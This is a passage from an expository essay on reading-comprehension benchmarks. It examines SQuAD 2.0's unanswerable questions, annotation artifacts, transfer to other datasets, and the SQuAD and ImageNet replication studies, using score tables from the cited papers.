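The workers' questions were harder for every architecture than the automatically generated ones. DocQA + ELMo scored 15.4 points lower on them than on the TF-IDF questions and 22 points lower than on the word-swap questions. Its score with the word-swap questions was 89.6, higher than the 85.8 it scored on SQuAD 1.1. If it did no better on the answerable half than it had on SQuAD 1.1, it must have rejected at least about 93% of the swapped questions. Some of the loss on the workers' questions may come from the answerable half, since a model trained on difficult unanswerable questions may abstain too often on ordinary ones.

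Rajpurkar and colleagues stress that the swapped questions lack variety, which may matter. But by their count, 41% of the workers' questions, like the swapped ones, rely on an antonym or on a different name, number or date. They did not report scores by type, so it is unclear whether those questions were easier than the rest.

The choice of replacement may matter too. Jia and Liang's program takes a similar word from a general table, so the new name may not occur in the paragraph, and a model can reject the question for that reason alone. Gautam and colleagues instead replaced a name with another of the same type from the same passage. When they added such questions to the SQuAD 2.0 training set, the F1 score of the smaller version of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, rose from 76.0 to 79.0. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019),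 adding rule-made questions raised the score of a BERT model of the same size by only 1.1 points, and adding TF-IDF questions raised it by 0.4. The training procedures differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The more important limitation of the 2018 comparison is that every model was tested on the same kind of unanswerable question it had trained on, so the 89.6 is an in-distribution score. A model could reach it by checking whether the paragraph supports an answer, or by learning to recognise the program's swaps. Testing the model that scored 89.6 on the workers' questions could show which it did, but Rajpurkar and colleagues did not do this.

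In *AGent*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with newer models. Their program pairs a SQuAD question with a paragraph that shares many of its words but wasn't written for it. It keeps the pair if at least two of six trained models give an answer, then filters out pairs that look answerable. Three experts reviewed a sample of the remaining pairs and found that 6% were still answerable. Tran and colleagues then trained six models, the base and large versions of BERT and of two successors, RoBERTa and SpanBERT. The table gives the average percentage of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained.

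| Training data | Machine-paired SQuAD questions | Crowdworkers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-paired SQuAD questions | 81.4 | 29.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49.4 | 79.2 |
| Machine-paired HotpotQA questions | 87.6 | 46.1 |

Models trained on the machine-paired questions rejected four in five of the held-out questions of that kind, but fewer than a third of the workers' questions. A developer who saw only the score of 81.4 could not have known this. Training on SQuAD 2.0 did not transfer well either, although the 49.4 may understate how well it transferred, because the program selects pairs that models of these same designs get wrong.

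HotpotQA is a separate collection of questions that require information from more than one paragraph. Models trained on its machine-paired questions still recognised machine-paired SQuAD questions as unanswerable, so changing the source of the questions hurt performance less than changing how they were made unanswerable. The score of 87.6 partly reflects the models labelling too many questions unanswerable, since they scored only 59.1 F1 on SQuAD's answerable questions.

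Tran and colleagues consider it unfair to compare the training sets on the workers' questions, because those questions are out-of-distribution for one group of models and in-distribution for another. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to decide which training set is better, but the comparison still shows how much a held-out score can depend on a match between training and test data.

### One architecture, two tasks

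The abstract of the 2018 paper describes a strong system that gets 86% F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and only 66% on SQuAD 2.0. This can easily be read as one trained model tested on both datasets. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), for example, says the score of DocQA + ELMo "dropped" from 85.8% to 66.3%.

The body of the paper makes clear that these are two models with the same architecture, one trained and tested on SQuAD 1.1 and the other trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0. The comparison shows that the new task was harder for this architecture to learn. This differs from the drop under AddSent, where Jia and Liang kept the trained models fixed and changed only the paragraphs. The 19.5-point difference also can't be divided into adaptivity, distribution and generalization gaps, because that calculation requires a single model's losses on both test sets.

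Testing a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set would not have been very useful, because the result would mostly reflect that the model had no way to abstain. A model that always answers gets zero on every unanswerable question. Even if it scored 85.8 on the rest, its total would be about 44, which is less than a program would score by always abstaining.

A fairer test of the diagnosis uses only answerable questions, which both kinds of model can attempt. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on each version of SQuAD, then tested all the models on the same answerable questions, with and without a distracting sentence much like Jia and Liang's.

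Training on SQuAD 2.0 seemed to make RoBERTa worse. It scored 84.8 on the ordinary questions, compared with 91.5 after training on SQuAD 1.1, and the distracting sentences lowered its score by more. But many of its errors were abstentions. RoBERTa answered about a fifth of the questions correctly without the distracting sentence but abstained when it was added. The results changed when Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain. The table gives F1 without and then with the distracting sentence.

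| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

On ordinary questions, the two kinds of training now gave almost identical scores, so learning to abstain had not damaged the models' ability to find answers. The distracting sentences still lowered scores considerably, but the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost between a fifth and a third fewer points.

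Most of the weakness remained without the guarantee, which supports the claim that the guarantee was one cause among several. This evidence is indirect, because SQuAD 2.0 removes the guarantee by adding tens of thousands of questions, many of which contain the same kinds of swap as the distracting sentences. Training on those swaps may have helped the models, whether or not removing the guarantee did.

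### How it became a citation for biased test sets

Many readers know the 2018 paper through a sentence in *Beyond Accuracy*, where Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models with small, purpose-made examples. They argue in their introduction that such tests are necessary because held-out sets tend to leave a lot untested and "contain the same biases as the training data". The only work they cite at that point is the 2018 paper, *Know What You Don't Know*.

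The citation fits the first half of the sentence well. The SQuAD 1.1 test set had a large gap because it contained no unanswerable questions. But Rajpurkar and colleagues make no general claim about held-out sets, and none of their experiments compares the biases of a training set with those of a test set.

Later works presented the remark as a finding. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021), which tests models on clinical notes, lists shared biases among the shortcomings that Ribeiro and colleagues "identify". *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook written by students in a Munich university seminar, states that Rajpurkar and colleagues "showed" that held-out sets contain the same biases as the training data. The students probably took this claim from Ribeiro and colleagues, since the wording is almost identical and both passages then cite Recht and colleagues for the claim that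 such tests may overestimate real-world performance. A few pages later, the textbook correctly describes SQuAD 2.0 as a response to the guarantee that every question had an answer.

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *SYNTHEVAL*. They write that test sets are "likely to contain similar biases", and cite the SQuAD paper alongside two others, including a 2011 paper by Torralba and Efros on bias in image collections. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates* (2024) makes the same claim without citing the SQuAD paper. Its reason is that held-out sets often come from the same distribution as the training data.

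The 2018 paper does not state that reason, so the reader has to supply it. Rajpurkar and colleagues identified a property that every SQuAD 1.1 question shares, so any split of the dataset leaves it in both the training and test sets. That much is clear without an experiment, but whether models exploit the property is an empirical question. The best evidence comes from Weissenborn and colleagues, Jia and Liang, and the later comparison of models trained on the two versions of SQuAD. Extending the conclusion from one property of one dataset to held-out sets in general would require similar cases from other datasets.

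In the 2018 paper's main result, a held-out test did expose a weakness. The score of 66.3 was on held-out questions from the same source as the training data. Rajpurkar and colleagues emphasise that models trained on examples like Jia and Liang's are no longer easy to fool with them, whereas the SQuAD 2.0 questions stayed difficult for models trained on tens of thousands of the same kind. The split by article was unchanged, but the test revealed more because the workers had added questions on which choosing the most related span earns no credit.

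## The biases of SQuAD 2.0 itself

Models soon caught up with people on SQuAD 2.0. On Stanford's official leaderboard, the best model of May 2018 scored 66.3 F1, against 89.5 for people. BERT reached 83.1 that November. On 20 March 2019, an ensemble built on BERT scored 89.474, 0.022 points above the human score, and in July 2019 RoBERTa became the first single model to pass the human score. IE-Net scored 93.2 in June 2021 and still led the leaderboard in May 2024. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models took 25 months to pass the human score on SQuAD 1.1 and 10 months on SQuAD 2.0.

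The comparison between models and people on SQuAD 2.0 favours the models. The workers behind the human score had about a minute per question, and Rajpurkar and colleagues broke ties between them in favour of answering, which lowers the human score whenever the right response is to abstain. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) adds that systems can pick up accidental correlations between the training and test questions, while people who haven't seen the training questions cannot. A model that beats people on SQuAD 2.0 may therefore be better at reading, or better at predicting what SQuAD's workers would do.

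Mislabeled questions illustrate the second possibility. If they are as common as the ratings that Gautam and colleagues collected might suggest, a perfect reader would score below 92, and IE-Net could have reached 93.2 only by abstaining on some questions that the passage answers. Neither conclusion follows from Rajpurkar and colleagues' own lower estimate.

### Questions with "not" and "never"

A model that checks its answer against the text should answer differently when a question is negated. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) fine-tuned the smaller BERT separately on SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA, TriviaQA (questions from trivia websites), Natural Questions (Google searches) and QuAC (one worker questions another about an article). They then used a program to negate every question in each development set, either by changing the verb, as in "Who was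 the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", or by putting "never" before the main verb. They kept the original answers as the reference, so a low score is good. It means the model stopped giving the original answer once the question was negated.

The SQuAD model scored 2.0 F1. This score must cover only the originally answerable questions, because a model that abstained on everything would otherwise have scored about 50. The fair baseline is therefore each model's usual score on answerable questions, which Sen and Saffari report in another experiment. The table compares the two scores, assuming Sen and Saffari scored all five datasets the same way. The last two columns give the share of training questions containing "n't" or "never" that are unanswerable.

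| Dataset | Usual F1, answerable questions | F1 after negation | "n't" | "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 2.0 | 85% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 42.0 | 31% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.9 | 37% | 34% |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.1 | 17% | 17% |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 52.3 | 14% | 6% |

Four of the models ignored the negation almost completely. The SQuAD model didn't, but this doesn't necessarily show that the unanswerable questions had taught it what "not" means.

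The last two columns suggest a simpler explanation. A third of all SQuAD 2.0 training questions are unanswerable, compared with 85% of the ones containing "n't". A model can learn to abstain whenever a question contains it, without working out what the negated question means. The pattern probably arose because workers had to write unanswerable questions with an answerable one in front of them, and adding a word like "never" was about the easiest way to do it. Sen and Saffari call the result an annotation artifact. They counted only the training set, but the same workers wrote the development and test questions under the same instructions, so the shortcut should work there too.

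A model that understood negation and a model that relied on the artifact would both drop the original answer, so the score of 2.0 can't distinguish between them. Negated questions that have an answer could. Gautam and colleagues told their annotators to count anything in the paragraph that isn't X as an answer to "What isn't X?" Under that rule, "Who wasn't the Norse leader" has an answer if the passage names anyone else, and a model that always abstains gets it wrong. Sen and Saffari did not score the model against such answers, or report how it did on the 15% of SQuAD's own "n't" questions that are answerable. The case for the artifact therefore rests on the label counts. However, adding "really", "actually" or "definitely" to each question lowered the SQuAD model's overall score only from 75.6 to 69.5, so the collapse wasn't a reaction to just any change in wording.

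In their comparison of the two versions of SQuAD, Tran and colleagues moved the negation from the question to the passage. One question asks what choice is typically left independent, and the passage gives the answer, "encoding". They added a sentence stating that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". A reader can ignore this sentence because it rules out base64 without changing the right answer. Three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost between 57 and 61 points of F1 when such sentences were added. The models went from answering correctly to abstaining on 38% to 45% of all questions, compared with 15% to 21% under distracting sentences of Jia and Liang's kind.

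Tran and colleagues suspect that the models find the sentence that most resembles the question and decide from that sentence alone whether an answer exists. If they are right, models trained on the revised dataset still rely on matching, but add a final check for conflict. The two attacks used different sets of questions, so they can only be compared roughly.

### How much of the score the wording explains

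The negation artifact is small. Rajpurkar and colleagues found an added or removed negation in 9% of the unanswerable questions they sampled, which corresponds to four or five points of the total score. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (Yatskar, 2018) reports that 16% of questions ask for the opposite of something in the passage.

Other words might also signal that a question is unanswerable. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) used a partial-input test to measure how well all such cues together predict answerability. They trained a BERT classifier to predict from the question alone whether it had an answer. On SQuAD 2.0 the classifier was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retro-Reader, one of the leaderboard systems, used the passage as well and was right 94.1% of the time.

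The classifier's score may slightly understate how strong the cues are, because only a third of the questions in its training data were unanswerable, while half of those in the test set were. Even so, most of Retro-Reader's performance depended on comparing the question with the passage. Asai and Choi were somewhat surprised by this and credit the workers, who seem to have written unanswerable questions that look much like answerable ones. The comparison can still be shallow. If a worker put a made-up name in the question, a model only has to detect that the name isn't in the passage.

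### When abstaining earns half marks

Sen and Saffari ran several more tests on their SQuAD model, but the results are weaker evidence of shortcuts than they can easily seem. A program that always abstains scores 50.1 on the development questions they used.

| What the SQuAD model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Question and passage | 75.6 |
| Passage with its sentences shuffled | 70.5 |
| First half of the question | 36.4 |
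| First word of the question | 22.8 |
| No question | 49.5 |
| Always abstaining | 50.1 |

When given no question, the model scored 49.5, which is 65% of its usual score but slightly less than it would have earned by abstaining every time. Sen and Saffari note that the model did better with no question than with one word of the question mainly because it got more of the unanswerable questions right. Abstaining is also a sensible response to a blank question.

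They also wrote a program that returns the first person named in the passage, whatever the question. It scored 26.7. If all those points came from correct names, the first person mentioned would be the answer to more than half of SQuAD's answerable questions, which is implausible. The program probably returned no answer when the passage named nobody, and so earned points on unanswerable questions.

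Shuffling the sentences lowered the score by 5.1 points. Sen and Saffari conclude that for many questions a model does not need to understand the structure of the paragraph. That is a fair description of the questions, most of which a reader can answer from one sentence. But the small drop isn't evidence of a shortcut, because a person would probably lose little too. An unanswerable question also stays unanswerable in any order, and if the whole loss fell on the answerable half, it was about ten points there.

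In another experiment, they replaced the answers to 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings from the same passage. The model still scored 32.1 on answerable questions, which they take as a sign that some questions are trivially easy. But the model may also have learned from the nearly 8,700 training questions that kept their correct answers, since the random strings don't follow a single rule that it could have learned instead. A model trained on the 8,700 alone would have been a useful control.

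The score from always abstaining also matters when models are tested on other datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, models trained on the other four datasets scored 49.8 (TriviaQA), 53.5 (Natural Questions), 39.4 (QuAC) and 52.1 (NewsQA). On QuAC, no outside model scored above 21.6. Sen and Saffari infer that SQuAD is an easier test. But the best outside score on SQuAD is only 3.4 points above the score from always abstaining, and 20.2% of the questions in Yatskar's sample of QuAC were unanswerable, which almost exactly matches the outside models' scores on QuAC. Much of the apparent difference in difficulty may just reflect how often abstaining is right. Yatskar's transfer results on SQuAD 2.0 are lower still. A model trained on CoQA, a conversational dataset with almost no unanswerable questions from which to learn abstention, scored 38.1, and one trained on QuAC scored 25.4, compared with 70.5 for one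 trained on SQuAD 2.0.

Sen and Saffari's best evidence for word matching comes from counting how many of the five models got each question right. When more of a question's words appeared in the passage, more models found the answer if there was one, and fewer abstained if there was none. Word matching would produce both patterns, but people might show them too, and there are no human scores to compare.

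### What kinds of question the workers wrote

Yatskar sorted 230 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 and 73 from QuAC into five types. In QuAC, unlike in SQuAD, the worker who asked the questions could not see the passage.

| Type | Example | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense built from names in the passage, or invented names | "What infinite hierarchy implies that the graph isomorphism problem s NQ-complete?" | 21.3% | 5.5% |
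| False premise | When is the correlation positive? (The passage calls it strictly negative.) | 21.3% | 0% |
| Wrong topic | How many earthquakes occur in California? (The passage is about Southern California.) | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Missing information | What is the record high in January? (The passage covers temperature extremes but omits this one.) | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Opposite of something in the passage | Who didn't cause the dissolution of the Holy Roman Empire? | 16.1% | 0% |
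| Answerable after all | | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Nonsense, false premises and reversals make up 59% of the SQuAD sample and 5.5% of the QuAC sample. Yatskar observes that some of these questions are unlikely to occur to anyone who doesn't already know the passage well. All three types also contain a word or claim that clashes with the text, which a model could use as a cue. Questions about missing information contain no such clash.

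SQuAD 2.0's training and test questions come from the same procedure, so both sets presumably contain many unanswerable questions that clash with the passage and few that ask for information missing from it. A model that learned to detect clashes, and otherwise returned the best match, would do well on the held-out questions but should do badly on questions that ask for missing information.

### Simple questions about single sentences

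Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, wrote a test made up largely of such questions, though not for that reason. They wanted to know whether SQuAD 2.0 prepares a model for practical use. They started from ACE, a corpus of mostly news text in which annotators had marked events along with their times and places, and asked where or when each event happened. Their test set, ACE-whQA, pairs each question with one sentence. It has three parts:

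- 238 questions have an answer in the sentence.
- 246 have no answer, and the sentence contains nothing of the right type. "He was arrested for his crimes" comes with "When was the arrest?"
- 250 have no answer, but the sentence contains a rival of the right type. "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election" comes with "Where is the loss?"

A person would find nearly all of these easy. Sulem and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0, and it scored 78.4 on that dataset's unanswerable development questions. On the new ones, it correctly abstained on 70 of 246 (28.5%) when there was no rival and 52 of 250 (20.8%) when there was one.

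They then tried training BERT first on MNLI, a language inference dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). One version kept all three labels. The other merged "implies" and "neutral", so the model learned only to tell contradictions from everything else. They then trained both versions on SQuAD 2.0 as before. All scores are F1.

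| Test questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | Three-label inference first | Two-label inference first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, all | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 78.4 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| ACE-whQA, answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| ACE-whQA, unanswerable, no rival | 28.5 | 75.6 | 47.2 |
| ACE-whQA, unanswerable, rival present | 20.8 | 46.4 | 26.0 |

Three-label training raised the score on the easiest unanswerable questions by 47 points, but raised the score on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions by less than one. The two-label model scored slightly higher on SQuAD 2.0 overall, though the difference is too small to be statistically reliable. A developer choosing by that score would therefore have picked the two-label model, even though it is much worse at abstaining on the new questions.

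The pattern fits Yatskar's typology. Missing information corresponds roughly to the "neutral" label, and the two-label model was not trained to distinguish "neutral" from "implies". If SQuAD 2.0 mostly tests whether a model can detect contradictions, training on contradictions should be enough to do well there but not on ACE-whQA. Sulem and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they conclude that all three labels matter for questions of this kind.

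The test sets are small, but even with about 250 items, the 95% interval is only five or six points either way, far less than the 50-point fall. The change of style is a more serious concern. SQuAD's passages average 120 words, while the test passages are single sentences with stiff questions built from a template. The model also lost 21 points on the answerable questions, so unfamiliar text must account for part of the fall. MNLI also consists of single sentences, so some of the benefit of inference training may come from getting used to them. That can't explain all of the benefit, because the two-label model saw the same sentences and gained much less on the unanswerable questions.

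Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did badly on the machine-paired questions in Tran and colleagues' *AGent*, and a change of style can't explain this, since both the questions and the paragraphs came from SQuAD. In the same study, those models rejected 86.3% of HotpotQA questions paired with two paragraphs that lacked the answer, so the ability to abstain sometimes carries over to another dataset. Part of that success may come from a general tendency to abstain, since the models scored only 51.1 F1 on answerable HotpotQA questions.

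### Questions from people who want to know

The unanswerable questions in Natural Questions came from people searching Google, who weren't trying to write unanswerable questions. An annotator later failed to find the answer on the Wikipedia page paired with each one. Asai and Choi examined 450 of these questions and found that 38% were too vague or ill-formed to have a definite answer. Another 25% were ordinary factual questions paired with a page that didn't contain the answer, and 20% needed a longer explanation than any single paragraph gave. Only 3% had a false premise, such as asking which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, when none did. In TyDi QA, a similar collection in eleven languages, a factual question paired with the wrong page was the most common case in all five languages they checked, at 50% to 74%.

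Models were less accurate at judging whether these questions had answers. A strong system for Natural Questions was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for Retro-Reader on SQuAD 2.0. Some of the gap reflects noisier labels, since two human annotators of Natural Questions agreed only 78.9% of the time. But Asai and Choi also found familiar errors. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and given a page about a different song, "My Life", the system confidently answered Billy Joel.

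Natural questions also contain giveaways. The classifier that saw only the question beat the best blind guess by 13.8 points on Natural Questions, slightly more than the 13.0 points on SQuAD 2.0. The questions it got right included "history of 1st world war in Bangla language", which isn't really a question, and several containing "which of the following", copied from multiple-choice tests without the choices. A random split would put these cues in both the training and test sets, even though no worker introduced them.

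## New SQuAD questions from news, Reddit and product reviews

Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0 differ in their passages, their questions and the people who wrote them, so a lower score on one could have many causes. Even human scores differ by about 10 F1 points between SQuAD 1.1 and NewsQA. Miller and colleagues removed most of these differences by repeating SQuAD's procedure on four sources of text. They chose SQuAD 1.1 because developers had been testing models on it for almost four years.

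### Repeating the procedure

Miller and colleagues obtained the SQuAD code from the dataset's makers. For the first new test set, they drew 48 unused articles at random from SQuAD's source list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using the text from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The other three sets use New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched passage lengths to SQuAD's in all four sets.

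Crowdworkers then wrote and answered the questions. They had the same instructions, screen layout, required qualifications and time per paragraph as the original workers, and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. But the platform used to recruit the original workers no longer existed, and each new worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. Each finished set contains between 7,938 and 10,065 questions.

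Miller and colleagues took over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, from the early BiDAF to BERT and XLNet, and ran them on the new questions as their developers had submitted them. For comparison, three of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set. They first practised on 500 training questions and checked their answers against the reference answers, which the crowdworkers behind the original human score had not done. They averaged 95.1 F1 on SQuAD, level with the best model.

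### Scores on the new questions

The table gives the average drop in F1 from the original SQuAD. The last column gives the slope of the line of best fit for the models' new scores against their old ones.

| New questions | Models' drop | People's drop | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

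People scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia questions than on the old ones, although the kind of text was the same. Their losses on Reddit and Amazon were hardly larger, so the change of text seems to have had almost no effect on their scores. The new Wikipedia questions may be a little messier than the old ones. When Miller and colleagues removed malformed questions and wrong answers from part of that set, the models gained 0.86 points.

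The averages exaggerate the contrast between models and people because they include many weak early models, whose scores fell the most. A fairer comparison uses only models that matched or nearly matched people on SQuAD.

| | SQuAD | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
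| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |

XLNet-123 and SpanBERT lost 9 or 10 points on Reddit and Amazon, while people lost about 3. The models read Wikipedia paragraphs, old or new, as well as careful graduate students did, but not product reviews, so someone relying on the leaderboard in 2019 would have overestimated how well they read in general.

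### Years of reuse had not inflated the scores

Plotting models' scores on the new Wikipedia questions against their scores on the old test questions gives an almost perfectly straight line. Overfitting to the old questions would make the line flatten towards the top.

The slope of 0.92 means that the best models lost slightly more than the weakest. XLNet lost 2.7 points and BiDAF lost 0.7. Mild overfitting could cause this, but human scores also fell by 2.7 points, which overfitting would not explain. Flaws in the new questions are therefore the more likely cause, since they most reduce the scores of those who had been answering nearly everything correctly.

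Years of ordinary reuse had not visibly inflated scores even on the development set, whose answers are public. Those scores closely matched scores on the private test set for all but three models, whose developers had trained them on the development questions.

The held-out method worked as intended. For 95% of the models, the old score predicted the score on new questions of the same kind to within 2.7 points. The method isn't designed to predict scores on questions from other sources, and the old score did not accurately predict scores on the Reddit and Amazon questions.

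In the three-part decomposition of a score difference, the adaptivity gap depends only on the old test set, so it is the same in all four comparisons. Subtracting the Wikipedia drop from the other three drops cancels the adaptivity gap and leaves 15.9 points for Amazon, 12.5 for Reddit and 2.3 for the New York Times. Apart from sampling error, which is about 0.6 points for a typical model on the Wikipedia set, these figures measure the distribution gap between Wikipedia text and the other sources.

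The 1.5-point difference on Wikipedia cannot be split the same way. It could mask a larger adaptivity gap if the new questions were easier than the old ones, but the human scores suggest they were harder.

### Better on the old test, better on the new ones

A slope of 1.36 means that two models ten points apart on SQuAD should be about 13.6 points apart on the Amazon questions. A developer who picked the model with the higher SQuAD score would usually have picked the better one for product reviews too, but would have misjudged how well it would do.

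Slopes above 1 mean that better models lost fewer points, but this isn't clear evidence that progress on SQuAD made models more robust, because a better model's errors can still grow by a larger factor. On Amazon, BiDAF's shortfall from a perfect score nearly doubled, from 22.8 to 43.8 points, while XLNet-123's nearly tripled, from 5.1 to 14.3. Miller and colleagues also fitted their lines on a probit scale, which stretches distances near 0 and 100 to reflect how hard the last few points are to gain. On that scale, the lines fit the Reddit and Amazon results better, and all four slopes are below 1, between 0.83 and 0.95.

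XLNet is an exception to the trend. It ranked first on SQuAD and on the new Wikipedia questions but 34th on the New York Times questions, where it lost 10.7 points of F1 and about 40 points of exact match. The closely related XLNet-123 lost only 2.2 points of F1 there. Miller and colleagues suspected that the newspaper's unusual punctuation characters were the cause, but replacing them did not help. Even a very tight trend can fail for the model with the highest SQuAD score, which is the one a developer would pick.

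### What the change of text did not test

Miller and colleagues could not explain why Reddit and Amazon were so much harder for models. They tested several possible causes by reweighting. For answer types, they scored each model separately on dates, people, places and other categories in SQuAD, then averaged those scores in the proportions found in the Reddit set. The different mix of answers predicted a loss of two or three points on Reddit, but the actual loss was 14.0. Differences in sentence structure between question and passage predicted a loss of 1.9 points. Passage length and the type of reasoning explained almost nothing, although 20% of the Reddit questions they labelled needed outside knowledge to connect the wording of the question and the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD.

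The cause of the drop is unknown, so it is only weak evidence that the models rely on shortcuts. Even a model that had learned to read Wikipedia properly might score lower on text with slang, typing errors and unfamiliar vocabulary.

The experiment also kept one source of shortcuts, the conditions under which the questions were written. The new workers followed the old instructions and wrote their questions while looking at the passage, and every answer was again a span of the text. Any habits that those conditions encourage should recur in all four new sets. The small drop on Wikipedia is therefore not evidence either way about whether models exploited such habits, and the drops on Reddit and Amazon may be smaller than they would be if the questions came from people who hadn't seen the passage.

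### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

Models can score lower on a new test set even when it contains the same kind of data and was built by carefully repeating the original procedure. On the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the leading model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Their ranks changed little, with the leading model dropping to third and AlexNet staying in 64th place.

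Accuracy depended heavily on which photographs were chosen. As in the original procedure, workers looked at a grid of candidates from Flickr and clicked on those that showed a particular thing, such as a goldfish. The share of workers who click on a photograph is its selection frequency. When Recht and colleagues matched the new test set to the old one on selection frequency, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. They built a second set from the same candidates, using photographs with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. On a third set, which used the most frequently selected photographs, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three sets were correctly labelled, but accuracy varied by 14 points between them.

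Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per photograph, the measured frequency is partly due to chance. Suppose a Flickr candidate and an ImageNet photograph both have a measured frequency of 0.75. Most raw candidates fit their label poorly, so the candidate's true frequency is probably lower than 0.75. ImageNet's makers had already removed the poor fits, so the true frequency of their photograph is probably higher. Matching on measured frequency therefore selects new photographs that are less clear than the originals.

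Engstrom and colleagues measured both sets again with 40 workers per photograph. On average, workers selected the old photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for the remaining noise, they could attribute all but 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the estimated 11.7-point drop to this difference.

The lost points are still due to the distribution gap, because the new photographs came from a slightly different distribution. But most of the loss can now be explained by the photographs being harder to recognise, for people as well as for models. The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, which removes the evidence that better models gained extra on the new set. The argument about reuse remains largely intact, since a slope of 1 still shows no diminishing returns. The SQuAD replication avoided this flaw because it matched passages on length, which a program can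 count without error.

### Why the scores fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the linear trend, as an illustration rather than a proven explanation. Every test item has a difficulty $\tau$, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Every classifier has a skill $s$ and gets an item right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the items gives its accuracy:

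$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

The probit scale plots $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, which undoes the outer function and leaves a straight line in $s$. With an old test set (1) and a new one (2), the new score is then a linear function of the old:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_2) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_1) + v, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

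If the new items are harder on average, $v$ is negative and every classifier does worse. If their difficulty varies more, $u$ is below 1, as it was for all four new SQuAD sets.

The crucial assumption is that one number describes each classifier, so all of them agree on which items are hard. This assumption fails if a model that reads the passage and one that relies on a shortcut reverse in ranking when the documents change. The tight linear fits for SQuAD therefore suggest that the leaderboard models had similar strengths and weaknesses, but they don't show that the models lacked shortcuts. The points would still fall close to a line if all the models relied on the matching rule, but steadily less as their scores rose, or if the rule worked about as well on Reddit as on Wikipedia.

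### When the trend breaks down

Later researchers looked for the limits of the trend, mostly with images. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on one image collection against their accuracy on another. The points fell close to a straight line for several pairs of collections, including satellite photographs from different years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks, and training a model for longer only moved it along its line.

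The trend did not hold for tissue slides. Models had to detect tumours in slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%, so the old test was almost no help in choosing between them.

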